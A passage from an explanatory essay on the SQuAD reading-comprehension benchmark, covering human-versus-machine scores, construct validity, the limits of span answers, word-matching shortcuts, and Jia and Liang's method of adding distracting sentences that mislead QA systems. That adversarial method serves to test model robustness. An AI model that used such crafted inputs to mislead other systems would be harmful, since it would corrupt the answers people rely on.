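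James Vincent collected the main objections in an article for *The Verge* (reproduced on downes.ca). Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told him that SQuAD was a benchmark for machine-learning methods and was not designed as a realistic test of reading comprehension in the popular sense. Goldberg said the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not the abilities of the humans. He added that the crowdworkers earned a few cents per question under time pressure, so "maybe they weren't really doing their best". Full Fact calculated the rate at six cents an answer and contrasted it with the $1 million prize in 2011, when IBM's Watson computer beat two former champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

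Goldberg's point about effort is fair, but he was too generous to the researchers when he blamed the press and publicists for the misunderstanding. Journalists exaggerated what the comparison with humans meant, but the researchers made that comparison themselves. The SQuAD paper says that its authors collected the extra answers partly "to get an indication of human performance", and it cites the human F1 of 86.8% as evidence that systems had plenty of room to improve. Stanford's official leaderboard has a "Human Performance" row above all the systems.

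Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, objected to the headlines on different grounds. He told Vincent that even elementary school reading tests are harder than SQuAD, because they ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. He also compared the systems to a student who does well on tests without knowing the subject. The systems could often find an answer by looking for the right type of word, such as a date for a "when" question. If that is right, a higher score does not show better reading, even when the human score is fair.

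Liang and Robin Jia had already shown that adding a distracting sentence could mislead such systems. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* uses this experiment to argue that "the test scores were real, but the conclusion was wrong". It dates the experiment to a few months after the headlines, but Jia and Liang published it in 2017, before the headlines appeared.

None of the critics dismissed the achievement. Pranav Rajpurkar told Vincent that before SQuAD, nobody could be sure computers would ever match people on factual questions about Wikipedia. Liang expected the systems to be very useful in practice.

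### Why did F1 take longer?

The January headlines depended on the choice of score. By F1, people stayed ahead on SQuAD 1.1 until September 26, 2018, when Microsoft Research Asia's nlnet system scored 91.7%, compared with 91.2% for humans. An earlier version had fallen 0.02 points short of the human score that month.

In March 2018, a system called QANet had an EM of 83.9%, 1.6 points above the human EM, and an F1 of 89.7%, 1.5 points below the human F1. It matched the reference answers exactly more often than people did, but its inexact answers tended to be further off. The formula for inexact answers gives an average F1 of 0.36 for QANet's and 0.50 for people's.

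We would expect this if the system had learned the convention better than the people had but was worse at finding the right fact. SQuAD 1.1 gave systems 87,599 training questions with answers, including many examples of where a SQuAD answer starts and stops. The crowdworkers received no feedback on their answers. Systems therefore overtook people first on EM, the score that depends more on starting and ending the answer in the right place.

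In the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang acknowledged that systems had passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1 but described them as "still far from true language understanding". Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the paragraph, so a system could choose whichever span looked most relevant without checking that the text supported it. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, and the best system they tested on it scored 66.3% F1, against 89.5% for people.

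The human lead lasted less than a year. On March 20, 2019, a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed the human score on both measures. Its F1 margin was 0.02 points, or about two questions out of 8,862. The unanswerable questions clearly made the test harder for the systems of 2018, but passing the human score was no more conclusive than it had been on SQuAD 1.1.

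Some later accounts of these results wrongly describe the human test as multiple choice, which makes the human scores look stranger than they are.

### What happened when the text changed

A claim about reading comprehension should hold for text from more than one website. To test whether SQuAD 1.1 results do, Miller and colleagues built four new test sets in 2019 and 2020, following the original method as closely as they could. They obtained the original team's code, used the same crowdworker interface and instructions, and matched passage lengths. Then they ran more than 100 systems from the leaderboard on the new questions without further training.

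The first set, again drawn from Wikipedia, tested for adaptive overfitting. Researchers had been submitting systems to the same SQuAD test set for years and keeping the changes that raised their scores, which can gradually fit systems to those particular questions. If that had happened, later gains on the old questions should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones. Miller and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between the two scores, in which each extra point on the old questions corresponded to about 0.92 points on the new ones. The best systems therefore lost slightly more than the weaker ones, and the top-ranked system lost 2.7 points. But the average fall was only 1.5 F1 points, and the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

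The other three sets used articles from the *New York Times*, posts from the discussion site Reddit, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Three of the researchers also took every test, answering about 1,000 questions on each.

| New test set | Questions | Average fall in F1, systems | Average fall in F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
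| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia questions, although the type of text had not changed, perhaps because the new crowdworkers' reference answers were slightly less consistent. They lost hardly any more on Reddit and Amazon, so informal writing seems to have barely lowered their scores. The systems lost at least eight times as much on those two sets as they did on the new Wikipedia questions.

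XLNet, a system from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, is the clearest case. It matched the practiced readers on the original questions, at 95.1% F1, and came within 0.1 points of them on the new Wikipedia set. On Amazon reviews, it scored 81.7% and they scored 92.1%. On the *New York Times*, its F1 fell by nearly 10 points, but its EM fell by about 40. This suggests that XLNet often still found the right part of the passage but started or ended its answer in the wrong place. The researchers checked whether unusual characters in the newspaper text caused the drop and found that they did not.

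The new questions don't seem to have been hard enough to explain the fall in the systems' scores. Miller and colleagues grouped the questions by answer type and calculated how much the new mix should lower those scores. For Reddit, they predicted a fall of two or three points, but the actual fall was 14.0. Grammatical differences between question and answer predicted a fall of 1.9 points, and the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none. Human scores also stayed steady, though unclear questions or bad reference answers should have lowered them too.

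The study is strong evidence that the systems of that period did not read better than people in any general sense, but it is a weaker measure of how far behind they were. The human scores came from three academics who had designed the experiment and knew what was at stake. They had also been reading newspapers and product reviews for years, while most of the systems had learned to answer questions only from SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs. Systems trained on several datasets give some idea of how much this difference in experience mattered. The best of them, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit and Amazon but still scored well below the people. Others gained little from the additional data.

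In the same study, systems with higher scores on the original SQuAD test also did better on all the new ones. An extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on Amazon reviews. SQuAD was therefore measuring something useful beyond its own text, but a score above the human one did not justify a claim about reading in general.

### Where the scores stand now

When machines passed humans depends heavily on whose scores are used for comparison. No system passed the practiced researchers' F1 score until April 2020, a year and a half after one first passed the official human score.

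| Human score | First system to exceed it |
|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, crowdworkers: 82.3% EM | Microsoft and Alibaba, January 2018 |
| SQuAD 1.1, crowdworkers: 91.2% F1 | nlnet, September 26, 2018 (91.7%) |
| SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers' vote: 86.8% EM and 89.5% F1 | Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK, March 20, 2019 (87.1% and 89.5%) |
| SQuAD 1.1, practiced researchers: 95.1% F1 | LUKE, April 10, 2020 (95.4%) |

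Even the last of these dates is uncertain, because the researchers answered questions from the development set and LUKE from the test set, and the margin of error on each researcher's score was about one point. The best F1 on Stanford's SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard, 95.7% from a system that LG AI Research submitted in July 2021, is also within that margin. The best on SQuAD 2.0 is 93.2%, from June 2021. Nobody seems to have given SQuAD 2.0 to practiced readers, so its human score still comes from the crowdworkers' vote.

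Researchers have largely stopped competing on the leaderboard. Its latest entries date from September 2023 and scored lower than people did. As of March 2025, the code behind the site had not changed since October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of software projects.

Developers still use SQuAD as one test among many. In 2025, the smaller Olmo 3 model scored 93.5% F1, between the crowdworkers and the practiced researchers but below XLNet, a system from 2019. XLNet's lead probably reflects familiarity with the kind of answers SQuAD expects more than better reading, because it was trained on SQuAD's own answers to select spans, while Olmo 3 is a general-purpose language model. The top scores also leave little room for improvement. If between 1.6% and 6.1% of the questions are ambiguous, a difference of a point or two between high scores may depend on which doubtful reference answers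 a system happens to match.

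## Which parts of comprehension does the span format leave out?

The human scores measure performance only on the questions on the test. Lai and colleagues also complained that spans limit the types of question a test can include. How serious this limit is depends on what a reading test should cover.

The SQuAD paper by Rajpurkar and colleagues described reading comprehension as "the ability to read text and then answer questions about it". Almost any test with a passage and some questions would measure that, and the definition leaves open which questions a good reader should be able to answer. Three groups of researchers tried to work this out between 2019 and 2021.

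### What should a reader be able to answer?

Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, began with a postulate: anyone or anything that can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it. They meant this as a sufficient condition, since there may be other ways to show understanding. They also set aside questions that depend on a separate fact. If a passage mentions a country that Trump visited but not its population, a question about the population is partly a test of geography. The remaining questions could cover at least these areas:

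- the structure of a sentence, such as who did what to whom, or which words a "not" applies to
- the structure of a paragraph, including how its sentences fit together and which person or thing each one is about
- the background knowledge that a reader needs to make sense of the text
- the implications of the text, such as that Bill will be sad if he loves Mary and she has just learned that she has cancer
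- the author's purpose, whether the author achieved it, and any deeper metaphorical point

Gardner and colleagues thought that SQuAD and the datasets modeled on it were a good start, but that most of them tested little beyond the structure of single sentences. They argued that SQuAD's question writers had an incentive to paraphrase part of the paragraph closely and replace a noun phrase with a question word.

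*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) quotes a similar definition from a 2013 essay by Christopher Burges of Microsoft Research. Burges required a machine to answer any question about a text that most native speakers could answer, in words those speakers would accept. Neither definition requires the answer's words to come from the passage.

For a fuller account of comprehension, Sugawara and colleagues drew on the construction–integration model, an influential psychological theory of reading. In this model, a reader represents a text at three levels. The surface structure consists of the words and grammar. The textbase is the set of statements in the text, with local links between them. The situation model is a coherent picture of the events, built partly from the reader's own knowledge, that covers time, place, causes, intentions and objects.

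Sugawara and colleagues illustrated the levels with a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower and wanders into a forest while her mother is asleep. To say who climbed out, a reader only has to understand the subject of one event. To say where the princess went after escaping, the reader also has to work out that "she" is the princess and that climbing out of the tower was an escape. Both answers are words in the passage. But they also asked what would happen if the mother were not asleep. The answer, that someone would soon catch the princess, is not in the passage, so they made this a multiple-choice question.

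*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), a study of whether language models recognize incoherent stories, still uses this account and describes building a coherent situation model as the central goal of comprehension. It cites a 1993 experiment in which readers immediately noticed details that clashed with the wider story, even when the neighboring sentences fit together. A question about a single sentence would not test whether a reader notices such clashes.

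In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) objected that researchers kept making reading tests harder without first deciding what a system should know after reading. They proposed that a reader of a story should at least know where people and things are, what happens and in what order, how events cause other events, and how the characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions.

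Dunietz and colleagues wrote that the span format "immediately rules out questions about inferred events or entities". One of their examples is a few sentences about a dog called Rover. It is raining, Allie arrives, and Rover runs out the door. He barks when he feels the rain and runs right back inside. Spans can answer where Rover ends up ("inside") and when he ran out ("When Allie arrived"). But a reader also knows that it is still raining at the end, which no sentence states. A reader can also explain that Rover went back in because he was outside, things outside get wet when it rains, and he would rather stay dry, but the only part of this explanation the passage states is that it was raining.

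For this reason, Dunietz and colleagues used multiple choice when they tried out their proposal. They wrote 201 questions about two stories from RACE and gave them to XLNet, the system that matched practiced readers on SQuAD. After training on RACE, XLNet answered 81.75% of RACE's own questions correctly but only 37% of the new ones, on which two people averaged 96%. The test was small, its wrong options were full of misleading words from the stories, and XLNet is now obsolete. Still, XLNet's low score suggests that a good result on an established reading test did not guarantee the basic knowledge of a story that Dunietz and colleagues had in mind.

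### Construct validity

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or reading comprehension, so researchers infer it from how people do on particular tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language-model benchmarks, defining construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that users care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark.

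A test can be strong on one aspect of validity and weak on another. Sugawara and colleagues adapted the psychologist Samuel Messick's list of six aspects to reading tests for machines.

| Aspect of validity | What a reading test needs |
|---|---|
| Content | Questions that cover the whole range of reading skills |
| Substantive | Evidence that right answers come from the intended reading process |
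| Structural | Scoring that matches the parts of the task, such as separate marks for finding the evidence |
| Generalizability | Reliable scores, and findings that hold for other datasets and systems |
| External | The expected relationship with scores on other language tests |
| Consequential | Attention to what happens when people rely on the scores, including the effects of bias and deliberate attacks |

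The span format mainly limits content, meaning the reading skills a dataset covers. A dataset could cover every skill and still fail on the substantive aspect if systems used shortcuts, which are cues that let them find the answers without understanding the text.

Validity is also different from reliability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still cover too little of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, more reference answers would make SQuAD's scores more reliable but would not add any missing types of question.

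### What did the collection rules exclude?

Some of the gaps come from the instructions to crowdworkers. Trischler and colleagues told NewsQA's question writers not to ask "how" or "why", "since their answers are not short". They made exceptions for "how far", "how long", "how many" and "how much". Yet Dunietz and colleagues count causes and motives among the four things every reader of a story should know about.

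Using spans did not require the ban, since a span can be as long as the passage and news articles often state the reason for an event outright. But Trischler and colleagues wanted short answers, and a long explanation would have given their workers more boundaries to disagree about. Workers could still ask some questions about causes, such as what caused a fire. In SQuAD, the question about what causes precipitation to fall has a one-word answer. The ban was most likely to exclude questions whose answers take some explaining.

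SQuAD's question writers had to highlight the smallest segment of the paragraph that answered each question. This rule suits names and dates, but for explanations it favors a single cause over the chain of events that connects the cause to the result. A reader who understands the whole chain cannot show it, and highlighting more of the passage than the reference answer contains lowers the score.

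### Summaries, attitudes and arithmetic

Other questions have no suitable span at all, however long the answer may be. Lai and colleagues gave examples from RACE.

One passage gives advice on eating sensibly during the holidays, and the question asks which of four options is the best title. The answer is "How to avoid weight gain over holidays". No single span combines the two ideas in this title without including a good deal of other text. One sentence mentions keeping "normal weight during the holidays", and a later one introduces "tips for preventing weight gain". The problem is worse for passages that never state their main idea.

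Another question asks about an author's attitude to industry awards for quieter equipment, with the options "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent". According to the passage, many people "optimistically thought" that such awards would lead to quieter appliances. "Suspicious" seems to be right, because the wording suggests that the author found these hopes naive. The only attitude word in the evidence is "optimistically", which describes other people, so a reader who highlighted it would give almost the opposite of the right answer.

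The answer to a question that requires arithmetic may not appear in the text. For example, a sentence might say that a park is open from 8 am to 5 pm, and the question might ask how many hours a day it is open. The answer is nine, but the word "nine" is not in the sentence. A reader could highlight the opening and closing times, but that would show only that they had found the right sentence, not that they could calculate the answer.

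The span format also handles answers poorly when they are spread across several places in the passage. In NewsQA, 5.68% of answers consisted of several spans. Joining nearby spans resolved 71.3% of these cases, leaving about 1.6% of all answers in separate pieces. This small share probably understates how often natural questions need a list, because the instructions asked question writers for short answers and answerers for a single span.

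### What kinds of answers are in the datasets?

Rajpurkar and colleagues used software to sort SQuAD's answers by grammatical type, and Trischler and colleagues did the same for NewsQA. The NewsQA percentages for each type exclude questions without an agreed span.

| Answer type | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Date or time | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Other number | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Person | 12.9% | 14.8% |
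| Location | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Other named entity | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8% | 22.2% |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Verb phrase | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Clause | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| Prepositional phrase | – | 3.8% |
| Other | 2.7% | 11.2% |

Names, dates and numbers make up 52.4% of the answers in SQuAD and 41.1% in NewsQA. Adding common noun phrases, such as "property damage", brings the totals to 84.2% and 63.3%. Most answers in both datasets therefore name a thing or give a quantity, and fewer describe an event or a situation.

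The share of answers that are clauses is about five times as high in NewsQA as in SQuAD, although only NewsQA's question writers had to aim for short answers. One reason may be that their instructions included model questions that need a clause for a full answer, such as what the journalist Fareed Zakaria had said about a choice by John McCain.

However, the grammatical type of an answer only roughly indicates what the question tests. "Gravity" is a common noun, but it answers a question about a cause. A clause may be a whole explanation or just a few words that a reader can copy from a sentence that closely resembles the question.

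### How much reasoning do the questions need?

Trischler and colleagues labeled questions from SQuAD and NewsQA by hand and classified each one by the hardest kind of reasoning it required. Lai and colleagues used nearly the same categories for RACE and compared the results.

| What the question requires | SQuAD | NewsQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words in the question with words near the answer | 39.8% | 32.7% | 15.8% |
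| Recognizing a paraphrase in one sentence | 34.3% | 27.0% | 19.2% |
| Inference from incomplete information or related ideas | 8.6% | 13.2% | 33.4% |
| Synthesis of several sentences | 11.9% | 20.7% | 25.8% |
| No answer, or no unique answer | 5.4% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Inference and synthesis together | 20.5% | 33.9% | 59.2% |

The comparison between SQuAD and NewsQA is more trustworthy because the same team labeled both, although the team had an interest in showing that its own dataset was harder. Both datasets use spans, so the format can't explain the 13.4-point difference between them. The difference more likely comes from NewsQA's longer articles and from its question writers not having read them.

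Two crowdworkers labeled each of 500 RACE questions. The workers also answered the questions and got only 73.3% right, so some were judging the reasoning behind questions they had misunderstood. They may also have drawn the line between paraphrase and inference differently from Trischler and colleagues. RACE probably does require more reasoning than NewsQA, since 53.9% of even the middle-school questions were labeled as requiring it, but the exact size of the difference is unreliable.

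Rajpurkar and colleagues had labeled 192 SQuAD questions themselves, and comparing their labels with the NewsQA team's gives some idea of how much the results depend on the annotators. They found that 13.6% of the questions required more than one sentence, close to the NewsQA team's 11.9%. Similarly, Sugawara and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which over 90% of SQuAD questions needed only one sentence. But Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that every question in their sample differed in wording or grammar from the sentence containing the answer, while the NewsQA team thought a keyword search could do well on the 39.8% it classed as word matching. Both can be true, because a question can share its important words with a sentence and still have different grammar, but they give very different impressions of how demanding SQuAD is.

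Even the harder categories include some questions that require only modest reading skill. One of the SQuAD paper's examples of multiple-sentence reasoning asks what collection a museum's theatre galleries hold. The passage names the galleries, and a later sentence begins "They hold". The reader only has to work out that "They" refers to the galleries.

### Can a narrow test still be valid?

A test that leaves out part of reading can still be a valid test of the rest. Rajpurkar and colleagues never claimed to cover the interpretative questions in advanced examinations. Dunietz and colleagues, among the format's sharper critics, accepted that existing tests might be good enough for uses that resemble them, such as a chatbot that looks up customers' questions in product documentation. People go wrong when they treat a score on these tests as a measure of reading in general.

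Span questions can still require several steps to answer, because the format limits only the form of the answer. *SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about the play *Hannibal and Scipio*. One sentence names Thomas Nabbes as the author, and a later one says that Thomas went to Exeter College. A reader has to connect the two to say where the play's author studied, but the answer is still a span, "Exeter College". HotpotQA (2018) and MuSiQue (2022) contain many such questions. DROP (2019) added counting and arithmetic, but its answers had to include numbers that are not in the passage as well as spans.

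These datasets show that span questions need not be simple, but the questions may still cover too little. Dunietz and colleagues argue that a test should cover the facts a reader should know, however many steps it takes to reach them. Neither multi-step questions nor a change of format guarantees that coverage. Dunietz and colleagues made the same criticism of RACE, because examinations for people rarely test what most people find obvious, such as whether it is still raining at the end of Rover's story.

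*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) raises a similar doubt about DROP. It describes language models that had done well on established benchmarks, including one with an F1 of 80.9 on DROP, but struggled with tasks in invented languages. It suggests that some of the benchmarks lack construct validity. This is rather weak evidence about reading, since a model could understand English passages well and still struggle with an unfamiliar language.

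Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. They advised designers to define the ability being measured, state which aspects of it they leave out, and check how far the answer format affects the results. By these standards, the SQuAD paper did reasonably well at admitting what it left out but poorly at defining comprehension. Their review also shows that reading can affect scores on tests of other abilities. The GSM8K paper, which introduced a set of school mathematics problems, attributed their difficulty partly to reading comprehension, and Bean and colleagues recommended measuring how much comes from reading and how much from reasoning.

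Xiao and colleagues divided comprehension into locating a fact in one sentence, inferring an answer from several sentences, and interpreting a whole document. They used SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA only to test locating, along with the children's stories of MCTest. They tested inferring with questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and RACE. They tested interpreting without a question-answering dataset, by having models put missing sentences back into a text, match subheadings to its parts and pick out its key sentences.

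Four language models tested in 2025 did better at locating information than at inferring or interpreting. Some of that difference may come from the unfamiliar tasks used to test interpreting. From SQuAD and NewsQA, the researchers kept only questions that seemed to depend on a single sentence, so the two datasets may also contain harder ones.

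## Can a system score well on span questions without understanding the passage?

Lai and colleagues criticized span questions because a system can answer many of them by searching for matching words. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups tested this claim, mostly on SQuAD. They found that a simple shortcut could answer many of the questions, and that the leading systems of the time behaved much as if they were using one.

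### How the shortcut works

The basic shortcut has three steps:

1. Work out the type of answer from the question. "Who" calls for a person, "when" for a date and "how many" for a number.
2. Find the sentence that shares the most words with the question, giving rare words more weight than common ones.
3. Pick a phrase of the right type from that sentence, preferably one close to the shared words.

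*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives an example from SQuAD that asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first says that building went on in numerous palaces and churches, then lists the best examples with years in brackets, ending with "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". A careful reader connects the two sentences to learn that these are building dates, but a system can get the answer by taking the date next to the church's name.

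Trischler and colleagues tested the second step by itself. Their program gives each sentence an inverse sentence frequency (isf) score and picks the sentence with the highest one:

- isf(S) = the sum of idf(w) over every word w that appears in both the sentence S and the question
- idf(w) = log(N ÷ n), in its usual form, where N is the number of sentences in the passage and n is the number that contain w

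A word that appears in every sentence adds nothing, since log(1) is 0. The rarer the word, the more it adds.

The answer to one SQuAD question is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage has three sentences. The table leaves out small words such as "the" and "in", counts "Bowls" as "Bowl", and uses natural logarithms.

| Sentence | Words shared with the question | isf |
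|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning was the first quarterback to lead two teams to multiple Super Bowls | quarterback (0.41), Super (0), Bowl (0) | 0.41 |
| He is the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, at 39 | quarterback (0.41), Super (0), Bowl (0) | 0.41 |
| John Elway held the past record, having won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38 | 38 (1.10), XXXIII (1.10), Super (0), Bowl (0) | 2.20 |

The third sentence is easily the best match. The answer must be a person, and John Elway is the only person in that sentence, so the shortcut gives the right answer. It does so without establishing that Elway was a quarterback, which a reader would infer from the comparison with Manning.

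Trischler and colleagues' program found the right sentence for 79.6% of SQuAD questions but only 35.4% of NewsQA questions. A news article has many more sentences than a SQuAD paragraph, so they joined neighboring SQuAD paragraphs to make longer passages and ran the program again.

| Text searched | Average number of sentences | Answer sentence found |
|---|---|---|
| One SQuAD paragraph | 4.9 | 79.6% |
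| Five SQuAD paragraphs | 23.2 | 73.0% |
| Seven SQuAD paragraphs | 31.8 | 72.3% |
| Nine SQuAD paragraphs | 40.3 | 71.0% |
| One NewsQA article | 30.7 | 35.4% |

Length therefore explains little of the difference. How the questions were written probably explains more, since only SQuAD's question writers had seen the text. The comparison may be a little unfair to SQuAD, though, because each paragraph of an encyclopedia article tends to have its own names and dates. A news story repeats the same few names throughout, so rare words are less useful for finding a sentence in it.

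Even on NewsQA, the program did about ten times better than picking a sentence at random. But finding the sentence that contains the answer is easier than finding the answer itself, so these percentages are not comparable with exact match scores.

### Did the systems of 2017 and 2018 use it?

Weissenborn and colleagues built the whole shortcut into a small neural network. It scored every span of up to ten words by how well the span fitted the expected answer type and how many question words were nearby, and it mostly ignored word order. On the development sets, it exactly matched a reference answer for 43.8% of SQuAD's questions and 25.8% of NewsQA's, with F1 scores of 56.2% and 37.6%. These results are direct evidence that a program that can barely represent a sentence can answer many of the questions in both datasets.

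The best systems were about 20 F1 points ahead on SQuAD, so they were doing something more. To find out how much more was needed, the team built FastQA, which reads the passage in order but leaves out other systems' elaborate comparison of each question word with each passage word. Instead, it uses a simple signal marking which passage words also occur in the question. Adding a yes-or-no version of this signal to the basic network raised its F1 on SQuAD from 58.2% to 71.8%. An extended FastQA reached 78.9% on the test set, above every other single system on the leaderboard when the team submitted it in December 2016.

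The 13.6-point gain shows that word matching was very useful, but matching alone may not have produced the answers. Weissenborn and colleagues suggested that a network with access to the question can also select which information to retain as it processes the passage.

They then inspected 50 of FastQA's correct answers and 55 of its errors by hand. The shortcut would have produced about 44 of the correct answers, and they blamed it for about 35 of the errors. One of those errors came from a sentence giving the dates of Fresno's record high and low temperatures. The question was about the low, but FastQA gave the date of the high.

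A system's errors are better evidence of how it reaches its answers than its correct answers are. If a shortcut and a careful reading both lead to "John Elway", that answer doesn't show which one the system used.

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, worried about another weakness of such inspections. People who read a system's errors tend to explain them by what they themselves found hard, without checking whether the system got equally hard questions right. So they sorted SQuAD's development questions by how six leading systems did on them. On 5,874 questions (55.6%), all six matched a reference answer exactly. On 429 (4.1%), none of the six gave an answer that overlapped with a reference answer. Rondeau and Hazen then looked for measurable features that separated the easy questions from the hard ones.

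The reading level of the text was almost useless for predicting which questions were easy. Two other kinds of feature worked better:

- **Nearby question words.** Questions were easier when more of their words appeared within ten words of the answer.
- **Answer type.** When the answer was a name, date or number, 72.1% of the questions were easy, compared with 44.4% of the rest. For dates the figure was 83.4%. Questions became harder as the passage contained more candidates of the same type.

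A classifier combining these features ranked a random easy question above a random hard one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a moderate success, and the figure is slightly inflated because Rondeau and Hazen trained and tested the classifier on the same questions. They concluded that the systems' strategy was "analogous to" the shortcut, but doubted that any system followed it literally.

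One of their examples is a question about when the Super Bowl will use Roman numerals again. The answer is "Super Bowl LI", but all six systems chose the only date in the passage, the day the league announced a temporary change to Arabic numerals.

Rondeau and Hazen blamed the dataset as well as the systems. Like Gardner and colleagues, they thought SQuAD's question writers tended to rephrase a sentence from the text, especially when the paragraph was hard to read. They considered good performance on SQuAD necessary but "not sufficient" to show that a system would do well in general. They recommended datasets whose questions were written independently of the passage, including NewsQA.

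Stronger systems made similar mistakes. Pugaliya, Route and colleagues (2019), in *Bend but Don't Break?*, tested BERT, a Google language model, which scored 88.5% F1 on SQuAD. They examined 100 of its answers that were scored as completely wrong. In 34 cases, BERT picked the wrong item of the right type, such as the wrong team. In 22, it took its answer from an irrelevant sentence that shared words with the question. But BERT made far fewer errors than FastQA, and 11 of the 100 answers were factually correct.

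### Adding a distracting sentence

If a system uses the shortcut, then a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it should mislead it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, produced such sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question so that the true answer no longer fits. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
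2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" added a distracting sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. In a passage about the Super Bowl, the new sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The BiDAF system answered "John Elway" before the sentence was added and "Jeff Dean" afterward.

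The isf program would not have made this mistake. The new sentence contains neither "38" nor "XXXIII", so the sentence about Elway still has by far the highest score. BiDAF probably failed because neural networks represent words as lists of numbers, with similar values for similar words. Jia and Liang chose their replacement names and numbers for this similarity. The resulting looser matching let these systems recognize paraphrases, but it also made 37 look much like 38.

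The experiment used 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set and 16 published systems. In the main version, the researchers tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. In a milder version, they added a randomly chosen approved sentence. They also gave both versions to crowdworkers and took the majority vote of three.

| F1 | Original passage | One random sentence added | Most damaging sentence added |
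|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The middle column gives the fairest comparison, because scoring the worst of several attempts also counts people's ordinary slips. There, systems lost 28.8 points and people lost 3.4. On the most damaging sentences, 96.6% of the wrong answers from four of the systems came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's wrong answers.

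This is the strongest evidence that the systems of 2017 relied on resemblance. It also exposes a gap in SQuAD. Its paragraphs seldom contained a close imitation of the answer sentence, so systems that could not tell the two apart rarely lost points.

Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on passages with distracting sentences, and its F1 on the altered test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when they put the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2%, compared with 34.3% without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

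### Withholding the question or the passage

A simpler shortcut would be to ignore the question or the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested for this on several benchmarks. For SQuAD, they used QANet, then among the best systems. In the passage-only test, they paired each passage with a random question. In the question-only test, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the answers to all of that passage's questions among them.

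| What QANet received | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| Passage only | 10.9% | 14.8% |
| Question only | 0.6% | 4.0% |

SQuAD did very well by this standard. On some other benchmarks, systems kept most of their score with half the input missing. For example, one system that filled in missing names in children's stories scored 74.9% with the story and 50.6% without it. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task and credited the span format, which forces a system to consult the passage.

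Their result is compatible with the others because the shortcut uses both the question and the passage, so removing either one disables it. The test shows that QANet needed both, but gives little evidence of how much it understood of either.

A less drastic change is to keep all the sentences but shuffle them. When Sen and Saffari tested BERT this way in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020), its F1 fell only from 75.6% to 70.5% on SQuAD 2.0, but from 60.1% to 48.2% on NewsQA. Most SQuAD questions depend on a single sentence, so shuffling might not lower a person's score much either. Sentence order seems to matter more in NewsQA, although its articles are also much longer and shuffling disturbs them more.

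### Did unanswerable questions fix the problem?

Rajpurkar and colleagues, who created SQuAD, accepted much of this criticism. Their paper on SQuAD 2.0 cited both FastQA and the distracting sentences, and traced the problems partly to the guarantee that every question had an answer in the passage.

"Know What You Don't Know" added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD. Crowdworkers wrote questions that fit each paragraph's topic and made sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, soon after, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks what the 1937 treaty was called. The passage doesn't say, but a system that only looks for a nearby name of the right type would answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

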